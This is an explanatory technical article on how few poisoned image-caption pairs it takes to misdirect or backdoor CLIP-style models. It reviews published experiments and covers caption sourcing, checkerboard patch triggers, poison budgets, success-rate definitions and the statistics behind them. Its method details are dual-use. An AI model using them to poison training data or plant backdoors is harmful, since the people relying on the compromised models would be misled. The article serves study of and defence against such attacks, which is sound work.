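# How few poisoned image-text pairs it takes to misdirect or backdoor a CLIP-style model

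## What a poison budget is and how attack success is counted

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, is a method for training a vision model on images and their captions from the web. Older vision models mostly learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand, each with one class from a fixed list. A CLIP-style model learns from whatever captions come with the images, and can afterwards sort images into classes that nobody specified during training. Nobody reads the training data, because there is far too much of it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original model on 400 million image-text pairs.

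Data poisoning exploits this by adding malicious pairs to the training set so that the trained model makes an error the attacker chose. The poison budget is the number of such pairs, or their share of the training set. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) gave two budgets that later researchers still start from: 0.0001% of the pairs to make a model mislabel one chosen image, and 0.01% to plant a backdoor, which is an error that a small patch triggers in any image. In their training set of 3 million pairs, these budgets are 3 pairs and 300 pairs.

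### How CLIP trains its two encoders

A CLIP model has two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training starts both networks from scratch and adjusts them together so that the embeddings of an image and its own caption point in similar directions, while those of mismatched images and captions point in different directions.

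Each training step draws a batch of *N* pairs. The encoders produce *N* image embeddings and *N* text embeddings, and the program rescales every one of them to length one. It then compares each image with each caption in the batch, which makes *N* × *N* similarities. Of these, *N* belong to real pairs and the other *N*² − *N* to wrong combinations. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in this form:

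$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right]$$

*I*ⱼ is the embedding of the *j*-th image in the batch, and *T*ₖ is the embedding of the *k*-th caption. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which for vectors of length one equals the cosine similarity and ranges from −1 to 1. The temperature τ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the networks; a smaller τ gives more weight to a given difference in similarity. The fraction in the left-hand sum is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image *j*, out of the *N* captions in the batch. The fraction in the right-hand sum is the corresponding probability of the right image for caption *k*, out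 of the *N* images.

Radford and colleagues initialized the temperature τ at 0.07. At that value, if an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to another, its own caption gets exp(0.2/0.07), or about 17, times the weight of the other. Fairly small shifts in an embedding can therefore change which text the model matches to an image.

The loss does not depend on whether a caption is true, so training brings the embeddings of an image and a false caption closer together just as it would with a true one. An attacker can therefore poison the model by adding images with false captions to its training data.

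There are two common ways to get labels from the trained model. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a short description of each class ("a photo of a banana"), embeds the descriptions with the text encoder, and gives each image the class whose description has the closest embedding. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 differently worded descriptions per class, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single wording. With a linear probe, the user doesn't use the text encoder, but freezes the image encoder and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings of labelled images. Carlini and Terzis trained theirs on 50,000 ImageNet images and assumed that the attacker has no access to this stage. Under that assumption, the attacker can influence an image's embedding but not how the classifier is trained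 to label it.

### One chosen image, or any image with a patch

In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one image and a wrong label for it, called the target label. Suppose the image is a photograph of a particular dog and the target label is "basketball". Every poisoned pair combines that photograph with a different caption about basketball, such as "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball". These captions make up the caption set. If the attack works, the trained model labels this photograph a basketball but labels other dogs as before.

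The attacker uses varied captions to make training more likely to move the image's embedding. Training can bring an image and a caption closer together by moving either embedding or both, but only moving the image's helps the attacker. With a single caption, the model could reduce the loss either way, but Carlini and Terzis argue that with many different captions, it is simpler to move the one image embedding than all the caption embeddings.

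A backdoor attack targets any image containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, instead of one particular image. Bansal and colleagues use "banana" as the target label. The attacker pastes the same 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard onto unrelated images (a street, a cat, a plate of food) and gives them captions about bananas. The patch is the only thing these images share, so the model learns to associate it with the captions. The model should then classify any image with the patch as a banana, including images the attacker has never seen. The patch covers about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

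Neither attack shows up in ordinary testing. Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy in any of the models they poisoned. A backdoor needs more poisoned pairs than targeted poisoning, which is not surprising, because the model has to learn a pattern and apply it to new pictures rather than just memorise a single picture.

### Poison count, poison rate and the corpora

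The poison count is the number of malicious pairs in the training set. The poison rate is that count divided by the size of the set. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write the rate as *M*/(*M* + *N*), where *M* is the number of poisoned pairs and *N* is the number of clean pairs, not the batch size above. Some researchers add the poison to the corpus and others overwrite existing pairs, but at these rates both methods give the same poison rate after rounding.

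A poison budget of 0.0001% is one pair in a million, and 0.01% is one pair in ten thousand.

| Training set | Pairs at 0.0001% | Pairs at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs (CC3M) | 3 | 300 |
| 12 million pairs (CC12M, RedCaps) | 12 | 1,200 |
| 15 million pairs (YFCC subset) | 15 | 1,500 |
| 400 million pairs (LAION-400M) | 400 | 40,000 |

The table is only arithmetic and doesn't show how many poisoned pairs an attack needs in a larger corpus. Carlini and Terzis got their backdoor figure from 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million. If the attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, a backdoor in 400 million pairs would take 40,000 poisoned pairs. If it depends on the count, something like 300 would still be enough, and a bigger corpus would offer no protection. Only experiments on corpora of different sizes can show which is right.

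The corpora in the table come up again and again in this literature:

- **Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M).** Sharma et al. (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, extracted and filtered image captions from billions of web pages, using the alt-text that web authors attach to images.
- **The YFCC subset.** Radford and colleagues took YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photos, and kept the 15 million or so with a title or description in English.
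- **Conceptual 12M (CC12M).** Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, loosened the CC3M filters and ended up with 12 million pairs.
- **RedCaps.** Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *RedCaps*, collected 12 million images and their captions from 350 topic forums on the site Reddit, posted between 2008 and 2020.
- **LAION-400M.** Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, drew 400 million pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped every pair whose image and text had a similarity below 0.3 according to an existing CLIP model.

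Several of these datasets are lists of links that can stop working. According to Desai and colleagues, CC3M had 3.3 million pairs after filtering, but by the time of their 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million. Of those 2.3 million pairs, 0.01% is 230 pairs, and 300 pairs are 0.013%. The difference is harmless here, but it is a reason to report the poison count and rate together with the number of pairs actually used for training.

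The poison count also covers only the pairs that reach training, not those removed by filtering. Carlini and Terzis inserted theirs directly into their own copy of the data. An attacker on the open web would have to get past any filtering the corpus builders apply, such as the similarity cut-off in LAION-400M.

### A minimum needs a threshold

Attack success rises gradually with the number of poisoned pairs, so a minimum poison budget is meaningful only for a stated success rate and setting. The three pairs in 3 million succeeded 40% of the time. Three pairs are therefore enough if the target is 40%, but a 90% target in the same setting would require more.

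Even with the threshold fixed, a budget that reaches it is only an upper bound on the minimum. To show that no smaller budget would work, researchers have to try smaller ones and see them fail. Huang and colleagues, for example, succeeded with targeted poisoning at 0.01%, a hundred times the rate in the headline result for that attack. They were testing a detector, which calls for a reliable attack, so their result doesn't show that targeted poisoning requires 0.01%.

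In the same paper, Huang and colleagues ran what they call a coarse grid search for triggers other than the checkerboard patch, looking for the lowest poisoning rate that guaranteed a high success rate. They settled on 0.07% for one attack and 0.1% for the rest. These "minimal" rates are the lowest on the grid that passed. The true minimum for each attack lies between its reported rate and the next one down, and that interval can be wide.

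If an attack with 100 poisoned pairs fails, one with a better trigger or better-chosen captions may still succeed with 100. The lower bounds in this field therefore hold only for particular attacks, and a better attack can lower them. The upper bounds are more reliable, because a budget that has worked once in a given setting remains sufficient in that setting, apart from luck in the training run.

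### Three different attack success rates

Researchers use the phrase "attack success rate" for at least three quantities, which differ in what they count as one attempt.

For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted the share that gave the chosen image the target label. Each training run counts as one attempt, so the success rate estimates the chance that the attack will work the next time someone trains a model on the poisoned data.

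Training dozens of models is feasible with 3 million pairs, at roughly 100 GPU-hours per model, but not with 400 million. For LAION-400M, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports a 60% success rate from a single model with ten target images, six of which were successfully attacked. Each target image therefore counts as an attempt, rather than each trained model. All ten images went through the same training run, so if that run was unusually easy or hard to poison, all ten results shifted together.

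Backdoor studies usually count how often the model assigns the attacker's target label to images containing the trigger. Bansal and colleagues paste the trigger onto the images of the ImageNet validation set and report the share that the model labels "banana". They leave out images that show bananas, since a correct answer is no evidence of a backdoor. With 1,000 classes, this exclusion changes the result by at most 0.1 percentage points. It matters more on a test set with ten equally large classes, where a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would show a 10% attack success rate if the target class were included.

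These rates measure different things, even when the figures are equal. A 50% success rate for a backdoor could mean that the patch works on nearly every image in half of the trained models and fails in the other half, or that it works on half of the images in every model. The difference matters to an attacker who gets only one try. The 50% that Carlini and Terzis report for their 0.01% backdoor could mean either, because they trained 32 models per setting but did not explain how they combined models and images into one figure. The first reading is at least plausible, because in their later experiment with smaller models, the same poisoning sometimes produced a strong backdoor and sometimes almost none.

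All three rates count a wrong label only if it is the target label. Errors in general would be a poor sign of an attack, because models trained on only 3 million pairs make so many anyway. For example, one of the poisoned CC3M models of Bansal and colleagues classified just 19% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. A model guessing at random among 1,000 classes would pick a given target label only once in a thousand tries on average, so even a 20% success rate is strong evidence that the poison had an effect.

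### How much ten attempts can tell

Six successes in ten attempts could easily have been four or eight. A confidence interval expresses how far the true rate may lie from the observed one, and for small numbers of yes-or-no outcomes the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *n* attempts, an observed success share p̂, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

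For six successes on ten images, p̂ = 0.6 and *n* = 10. The term *z*²/2*n* is 0.192, so the first part of the numerator is 0.792. The terms under the square root are 0.024 and 0.0096, which add up to 0.0336. Its root is 0.183, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.359. The denominator is 1.384. The interval runs from (0.792 − 0.359)/1.384 to (0.792 + 0.359)/1.384, or from about 31% to 83%. An observed rate of 60% on ten images is thus compatible both with an attack that usually fails and with one that works four times in five.

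The textbook alternative, p̂ ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*), gives 30% to 90% for the same data, but it is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If all ten attempts succeed, its interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain to work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both formulas on simulated data with known true rates. Even with 100 outcomes, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson intervals came close to their nominal level even with small samples. The same arithmetic applies to any series of yes-or-no results, not just language model evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also ranks Wilson among the two best methods for such data.

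Huang and colleagues report a 100% success rate for targeted poisoning, but they tested it on one randomly selected image. The Wilson interval for one success in one attempt runs from 21% to 100%.

It also assumes that the attempts are independent and are the kind we want to measure. Suppose a single backdoored model gives the target label to half of 50,000 triggered images. The interval around 50% is then less than one percentage point wide, which is a precise estimate for that model. But for estimating how often the attack works across training runs, *n* is 1 because there is only one model.

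## Three poisoned pairs in three million: mislabelling one chosen image

The 0.0001% budget comes from an experiment in which Carlini and Terzis put one picture into CC3M three times, each time with a different caption naming the same wrong object. In about 40% of such attempts, the trained model chose the attacker's label from the 1,000 ImageNet labels when shown that picture. The paper first appeared in 2021, and its headline numbers changed in the final version, an oral presentation at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022.

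### Where the captions come from

If *x*′ is the chosen picture, the poison set is

$$\mathcal{P}=\{(x',c) : c\in \text{caption set}\}$$

The number of poisoned pairs therefore equals the number of captions, and using more captions makes the attack stronger. The attacker leaves the rest of the corpus unchanged.

Carlini and Terzis describe two sources of captions. One is the training set, which they search for every caption containing the target label's name. For "basketball", this finds "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team", which is what the attacker wants, but also "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", which is about a hoop. They accept some bad captions because most of the results fit.

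This source doesn't have enough captions for uncommon labels. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ToxicTextCLIP* that in a corpus of a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes have too few captions for an attack that needs 30. Three captions are much easier to find, but Carlini and Terzis used up to 512 poisoned pairs per picture.

The other source is the list of 80 templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for zero-shot classification, which gives captions such as "a photo of a basketball" and "a toy basketball". The attacker uses some of the 80, or repeats them to make more than 80 pairs. This assumes a better-informed attacker, because the zero-shot classifier uses the same templates. Every poisoned pair therefore pulls the picture directly towards text that the classifier will later compare it with.

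Carlini and Terzis don't state which source produced the 40%. In describing their backdoor attack, though, they write that they "no longer" use captions that assume knowledge of the prompts, which suggests they did for the targeted attack. If so, 40% is the success rate of an attacker who knows how the victim will phrase the class descriptions, and an attacker who has to guess might do somewhat worse.

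### Moving the picture instead of the text

The attacker varies the captions so that training moves the picture's embedding, because moving one picture is simpler than moving every caption. Clean training pairs probably also make the captions harder to move. If the picture shows a dog and the target label is "basketball", the poisoned captions share words with the captions of real basketball photographs, so moving them towards the dog would raise the loss on the clean pairs. The dog picture appears in no clean pair, so its embedding is less constrained.

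This argument is plausible, but the text encoder is a real alternative, as Yang, He and colleagues showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022). They trained OpenAI's finished CLIP model further on small captioned collections to which they had added false pairs. These pairs matched captions of one class with images of another, such as captions about sheep with images of aeroplanes. Compared with a model given the same further training on clean data, the poisoned model had shifted its image embeddings more than its text embeddings.

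They then froze one encoder at a time. To measure the attack, they searched with captions about sheep and recorded the rank of the highest-placed aeroplane image. Its average rank was about 48 before any further training, 2.2 after training both encoders, 3.0 after training only the image encoder, and 3.5 after training only the text encoder. Training either encoder alone can therefore produce most of the attack's effect.

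Yang and colleagues poisoned whole classes, using many images as well as many captions, and they started from a model that could already recognise sheep and aeroplanes. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how well varied captions protect an attack on a single image when training starts from scratch. The linear probe that Carlini and Terzis ran, described below, provides better evidence on that.

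### The training runs

For each attempt, Carlini and Terzis chose a random image from the CC3M validation set, which is separate from the training data, and a random ImageNet class as the target label. They then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs to either CC3M or the 15-million-pair YFCC subset.

All their models, including the ones for the backdoor experiments, share one training setup:

- **Networks:** a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the image encoder, and a Transformer as the text encoder
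- **Batch size:** 1,024 pairs
- **Length:** 30 epochs, or passes through the training set
- **Optimizer:** stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.02
- **Hardware:** 8 V100 GPUs, for about 100 GPU-hours per CC3M model and 600 per YFCC model

They used an open-source reimplementation of CLIP because OpenAI had not released its training code. The reimplementation appears to be faithful. According to its developers' description, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, a ResNet-50 trained with it on the YFCC subset reached 32.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 31.3% for OpenAI's model trained on the same data.

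With three poisoned pairs and 30 epochs of training, the model sees the poisoned picture 90 times. Training on CC3M takes about 88,000 batches, so the picture appears in roughly one batch in a thousand, nearly always in just one poisoned pair. In the other batches, nothing directly reinforces the false association, and the updates from ordinary pairs may weaken it.

### How many trials stand behind each point

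The success rate is a share of 32 trained models. Carlini and Terzis explain in their section on backdoors that the targeted experiment needed only 32 models in total, rather than 32 for each poison count, because several targeted attacks can share a model. The backdoor experiment needed 32 models for every setting.

Several target pictures can reasonably share a training set, because a false label for one picture should hardly affect another. But "three in three million" counts only the poisoned pairs for one picture, and the same training set also held poisoned pairs for other pictures. If, for example, each model had one target picture for each poison count (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512), its training set would contain 1,023 poisoned pairs, or 0.034%. The extra pairs probably gave the attack little help, because they concern other pictures and mostly other labels.

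Sharing also leaves the number of trials unclear. Each point on the curve rests on 32 trials if every model held one target at each poison count, more if it held several targets per count, and fewer if the 32 models were divided between the two corpora. There is some reason to suspect that the number is small for YFCC, because 32 models at 600 GPU-hours each would take 19,200 GPU-hours. That is about twice the compute used for the backdoor experiment, which Carlini and Terzis already say takes too much compute to repeat for their ablations.

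### What three pairs achieved

Chance can't explain the attack's 40% success rate against zero-shot classification with three poisoned pairs in CC3M. Yao and colleagues ran a similar attack on 24 pictures and found that models trained without poison gave none of them its target label.

The result applies to a picture that the model saw during training, so we can't infer from it how the model would label another photograph of the same dog. Carlini and Terzis explain the attack as a form of overfitting, in which the network memorises individual training examples, including the false ones.

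They also tested linear probes and report that, for targeted poisoning, the probe was vulnerable if and only if the zero-shot classifier was. This is good evidence that the attack works as they intended. A linear probe never uses the text encoder, so if training had moved only the caption embeddings, the zero-shot classifier could have failed but the probe would not have. For the probe to give the target label, the image's own embedding has to lie among those of the target class. This also means the attack doesn't work merely by matching the 80 templates, because the probe doesn't use them.

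The poisoned models kept their ordinary zero-shot accuracy, as expected with so few false pairs. An attacker who wants a better than 40% chance of success can add more pairs, and 30 would be only 0.001% of the corpus.

### Why the first version had lower numbers

In the paper's first version, the attacks needed a smaller share of poisoned pairs, 0.005% for the backdoor and under 0.0001% for targeted poisoning. A blog post from that time, jpaynter's *How Do We Attack a Contrastive Model?* (2021), still gives the old result that two poisoned pairs in 3 million (0.00007% of CC3M) fooled the model 60% of the time. In the final version, three pairs succeed only 40% of the time, so the attack seems to have become weaker.

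The likely reason is a stricter definition of success. According to jpaynter, the original plot showed how often the target label was among the model's top five. The final version counts an attempt as a success only if the target label ranks first. A poisoned picture of a dog could easily have "basketball" as its third-ranked label, behind two dog breeds, which would count as a success only under the old definition. The two results are therefore compatible, and 40% is the figure for actual misclassification.

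This explains the targeted figure. It might also explain why the backdoor figure doubled from 0.005% to 0.01% (150 pairs to 300), but the published paper gives no reason for that change. Articles from 2021 that mention 0.005% are quoting the old abstract correctly. Such small percentages are easy to misstate, and the same blog post gives the targeted budget as 0.0001% in its summary and 0.001% further down.

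### Is a larger corpus hardly harder to poison?

On the YFCC subset, 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude that YFCC "isn't much harder" to poison than CC3M, despite being five times as large.

| | CC3M | YFCC subset |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3 million | 15 million |
| Poisoned pairs per picture | 3 | 15 |
| Poison rate per picture | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
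| Appearances of the picture in training | 90 | 450 |
| Share of batches containing the picture | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |
| Zero-shot attack success | 40% | 20% |

The attack's success might depend only on the poison rate, which would make sense if the amount of ordinary training between two appearances of the picture matters. The rate is the same in both corpora, so the attack should then succeed equally often in each. Success might instead depend only on the number of poisoned pairs, because that determines how many times the picture appears in total. In that case, 15 pairs in YFCC should work at least as well as three in CC3M, and probably much better.

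The observed success rate fell by half, which fits neither rule. Taken at face value, the drop means that the number of poisoned pairs needed grows faster than the corpus, so an attacker who wants 40% success on YFCC needs more than 15. The larger corpus is then "not much harder" to poison only in the sense that 15 pairs, or even 50, are still very few among 15 million.

But the gap could be luck. Assume 32 trials for each corpus, so that 40% is 13 successes and 20% is 6. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 26% to 58% and from 9% to 35%, and they overlap. A direct comparison is better than looking at overlap, and Fisher's exact test provides one. There are 19 successes in 64 trials. If both corpora had the same true success rate, the probability that exactly *k* of the 19 would fall on the CC3M side is

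$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{32}{k}\binom{32}{19-k}}{\binom{64}{19}}$$

Summing this over *k* ≥ 13 gives 0.050. A gap of the same size in the other direction would be equally surprising, so we double it to about 0.10. With 7 successes on YFCC instead of 6, which also rounds to about 20%, the result is 0.18. So if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would still occur about 10% to 18% of the time, which is too often to rule out a pure rate rule.

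The count rule is harder to reconcile with the results. It predicts that 15 pairs succeed as often in YFCC as in CC3M, where the success rate presumably keeps rising after three pairs. If 15 pairs succeeded 60% of the time in CC3M, the chance under this rule of at most 7 successes in 32 trials on YFCC would be about one in 78,000.

These conclusions assume 32 trials per corpus. If each model had three target pictures at each poison count, there would be 96 trials per corpus, and the same gap would be about three standard errors wide, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 16 trials per corpus, we could learn almost nothing from the comparison. Whether the rate rule holds therefore depends on the number of trials, which Carlini and Terzis don't make clear.

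If the gap is real, the cause might be YFCC's content rather than its size. YFCC consists of photographs with titles and descriptions that users wrote, while CC3M has filtered alt-text. Yao and colleagues provide a partial check, because they trained on samples of one million pairs from each. Their baseline, an existing attack with 35 poisoned pairs per picture, succeeded on 15 of 24 pictures in CC3M and 16 of 24 in YFCC, so YFCC doesn't look harder to poison in this comparison. But 35 pairs in a million is 35 times the rate that Carlini and Terzis used, and a difference at very low rates could disappear at higher ones.

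Another possible explanation is the size of the network. The runs on both corpora used the same ResNet-50 architecture and trained for 30 epochs. If the attack relies on memorising single examples, a network of fixed size may memorise each one less well when it has to fit five times as many pairs, which would lower the success rate even at a constant poison rate. The cleanest test would be to poison a random 3-million-pair subset of YFCC with three pairs, so that only the size of the corpus differs from the 15-million-pair runs.

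Yang and colleagues did something like this on a small scale. They cut the captioned image collection COCO to a half and a quarter of its size, kept the poison rate at 0.24%, and found no relation between the size of the data and the success of the attack. That is consistent with a rate rule, but the experiment tested class-to-class poisoning of a pretrained model, at a rate more than two thousand times higher than 0.0001%. None of this settles what happens at hundreds of millions of pairs, where *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports 60% success with 1,000 poisoned images whose captions the attacker could not choose.

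### A thousand times fewer than in semi-supervised learning?

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes an earlier attack that needed to poison 0.1% of the data, which Carlini and Terzis call "a factor of 1000× higher" than their own budget. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled images and then trains on those predictions.

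An attacker who can add only unlabelled images cannot assign the wrong label directly. Carlini instead inserted a series of blended images that gradually turn a labelled picture of the target class into the chosen picture. The model labels the start of the series correctly, then gives the same label to the next, nearly identical image and trains on that guess. As this repeats, the label spreads along the series to the chosen picture. A gap in the series can stop the label from spreading, so the attack needs a good number of images.

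At 0.1%, the attack succeeded in 67% of trials on average over three datasets and three training methods, with eight trials for each combination. The factor of 1,000 is correct for poison rates, but the number of poisoned examples differs by a factor of only about 17, since 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images is 50, compared with three. The rest of the factor comes from CC3M being 60 times as large as CIFAR-10.

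Another of Carlini's experiments narrows the gap further. To try 1,600 combinations of pictures, Carlini halved the unlabelled data and shortened the training, but kept the poisoning rate at 0.1%. With about 25 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 51% of the time. That is about eight times as many poisoned examples as the three pairs that succeeded 40% of the time. However, CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a wrong label matches the attacker's by accident far more often than it would with 1,000 classes.

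The 0.1% was also only the lowest rate in the main comparison, not a minimum. Success at that rate depended heavily on how Carlini spaced the blended images. The best spacing worked in seven of eight trials and the worst in none. A better design might work at a lower rate.

The two attackers also have very different powers. The one who poisons CLIP writes the captions, which act much like labels, whereas the supervised attacks that need about 1% of the data must give every poisoned image a correct label. The fairest comparison may therefore be with supervised learning in which the attacker can mislabel images. There, as Carlini notes, a deep network that can memorise its training data will learn a wrong label if someone attaches it to the picture, so three pairs is not an especially low number. CLIP even makes the attacker's task a little harder, because the attacker can only try to move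 the picture's embedding and hope that the classifier built on top will assign it the target label.

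## Three hundred poisoned pairs in three million: the patch backdoor

Targeted poisoning gives one picture many false captions. To plant a backdoor instead, Carlini and Terzis use a different picture in every poisoned pair and paste the same small patch onto each one. With 300 such pairs in CC3M, or 0.01% of the dataset, they report a 50% attack success rate against zero-shot classification.

### One patch on many pictures

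With *n* poisoned pairs, the poison set is

$$\mathcal{P}=\{(x_1\oplus b,\,c_1),\;\ldots,\;(x_n\oplus b,\,c_n)\}$$

Here each *x* is a different ordinary picture, each *c* is a caption from the caption set, *b* is the 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch, and ⊕ means pasting the patch onto the picture. The patch sits in the upper left corner of both the poisoned images and the test images.

All the captions come from the training set, so the attacker needs many that name the target label. In Yao and colleagues' set of a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 such captions. CC3M is three times as large, so most classes probably have fewer than 90. An attacker who needs 300 would then have to repeat captions or pick a common class. Carlini and Terzis don't say which they did, and if they favoured common classes, the 50% figure may not hold for rare ones.

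The attacker wants the backdoor to work on unseen pictures, so the model must learn a general rule that the patch goes with the target label whatever else the picture shows. Memorising the 300 poisoned pictures one by one would reduce the training loss without teaching the model this rule.

Using varied pictures makes the model more likely to learn the general rule that links the patch to bananas. Suppose one poisoned pair has a picture of a street and a caption about bananas. Training on it links both the street and the patch to bananas. The corpus also contains many clean pictures of streets with captions about streets, and these undo the link between streets and bananas. The link between the patch and bananas remains because no clean picture contains the patch, and each of the other 299 poisoned pairs strengthens it.

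An experiment without captions suggests that they are essential to this attack. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) attacked methods that train an image encoder on pictures alone, mostly by bringing the embeddings of two altered versions of the same picture close together. When they pasted a patch onto a random 5% of the training pictures, the model didn't link it strongly to any class, and accuracy on patched test images fell by only about 5 percentage points. When they pasted it only onto pictures of one class, a model trained the same way learned to associate the patch with that class, even when only 0.5% of the training pictures were patched. In CLIP, the patched pictures can be unrelated because their captions supply what they have in common.

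### Why a backdoor takes more poison than one picture

The patch backdoor uses 300 poisoned pairs, a hundred times as many as the 3 that target a single picture, and its success rate is similar, at 50% compared with 40%. Over 30 epochs of training, the patch appears 9,000 times, in about one batch in ten, while the single picture appears 90 times.

Two earlier attacks on face recognition show the same pattern. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added mislabelled photographs to about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. In all ten repetitions, five noisy copies of one photograph were enough to make the model mistake the person in it for someone else, even in new noisy copies. They needed 57 pictures to make it misidentify people wearing a certain pair of sunglasses about 90% of the time. They attribute the difference to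 the wider range of images on which the sunglasses have to work.

Their ratio is only about 11, but it could well be higher, since they report no attempt with fewer than five copies. The factor of 100 for CLIP is also rough, because it compares two budgets that Carlini and Terzis tested, not two minimums, and because the targeted attack probably had better captions, taken from the zero-shot templates.

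The number of poisoned pictures an attack needs may also depend heavily on the trigger. Chen and colleagues also tried fainter glasses, blended into the training pictures at 20% opacity. With 57 poisoned pictures, medium-sized purple sunglasses still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but large black-framed glasses succeeded only 7% of the time. The researchers suspect that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

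### Three budgets and 96 models

Carlini and Terzis tested 150, 300 and 1,500 poisoned images in CC3M and trained 32 models for each number, using the same setup as for targeted poisoning.

| Poisoned pictures | Poison rate | Rate as printed in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,500 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The lowest poisoning rate printed in the paper, 0.0005%, should be 0.005%. The printed rate would mean 15 poisoned pictures out of 3 million, but the caption of the results plot gives the range as 150 to 1,500, and elsewhere the paper correctly converts 75 pictures to 0.0025%. Readers who miss the error will think the paper tested a backdoor with 15 pictures, only five times as many as the targeted attack used.

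They tried so few budgets because of the cost, since each budget needed its own 32 models. One training run took about 12 hours on 8 GPUs, which makes

$$3\times 32\times 12\times 8 = 9{,}216$$

The backdoor experiments took 9,216 GPU-hours in total, or about 10,000. The paper's printed product leaves out the factor of 8 for the number of GPUs, which gives only 1,152. A single machine with 8 GPUs would need 48 days. Testing ten budgets instead of three would have taken about 31,000 GPU-hours. Testing the same three budgets on the YFCC subset, at 600 GPU-hours per model, would have taken 57,600, which is probably why the researchers planted backdoors only in CC3M.

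The attack worked half the time with 300 pictures, but the experiment tested too few budgets to establish a minimum. It tried only one smaller budget, and Bansal and colleagues later succeeded with 75 pictures. The next larger budget was 1,500, which leaves a wide range for the number an attacker would need to reach, say, 75% success.

### What the 50% counts

Carlini and Terzis write that they follow "the same protocol" as for targeted poisoning. The literal reading is that they tested one patched picture on each of 32 models and the attack succeeded on 16, but they may instead have averaged over many patched pictures per model.

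If the 50% success rate means that the attack worked on 16 of 32 models, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 34% to 66%. If it is instead an average of each model's success rate over many pictures, the interval would be no wider. Rates that average 50% vary most when half the models score 100% and the other half 0%, which is statistically the same as 16 successes in 32 trials. If all the models scored close to 50%, the interval would be much narrower. Either way, the attack's average success rate in this setting is probably between one third and two thirds.

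There are two reasons to suspect that the models differed a lot. Carlini and Terzis switched to another measure for their later experiments, which they say has "a much lower variance" than the success rate. And Saha and colleagues, who do report each target class separately, found large differences between classes at a fixed poison rate of 0.5%. With one training method, their backdoor worked on about 6% of the test images when the target was "vacuum cleaner" and on 74% when it was "gas mask". They changed the trigger along with the target, so either could explain the gap. If Carlini and Terzis also drew a new target label for each model, as they did in the targeted experiment, their 50% could be an average over some very easy labels and some very hard ones.

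It is clearer what the 50% covers: only zero-shot classification, and only images with the patch in the same corner as during training.

### When the linear probe resists

In the targeted experiment, the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. With the backdoor, however, Carlini and Terzis found that a zero-shot classifier can be vulnerable even when a linear probe on the same model is not. They leave the explanation to future work.

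One possible explanation is that the zero-shot classifier compares an image with text, while the linear probe uses labelled photographs to learn where images of each class lie. The poisoned pairs train the model to place patched images close to text about the target label. A patched street scene could move close enough to text about bananas for the zero-shot classifier to label it a banana, while remaining far from the photographs of bananas. The image also still shows a street, and the probe may give more weight to the street's features.

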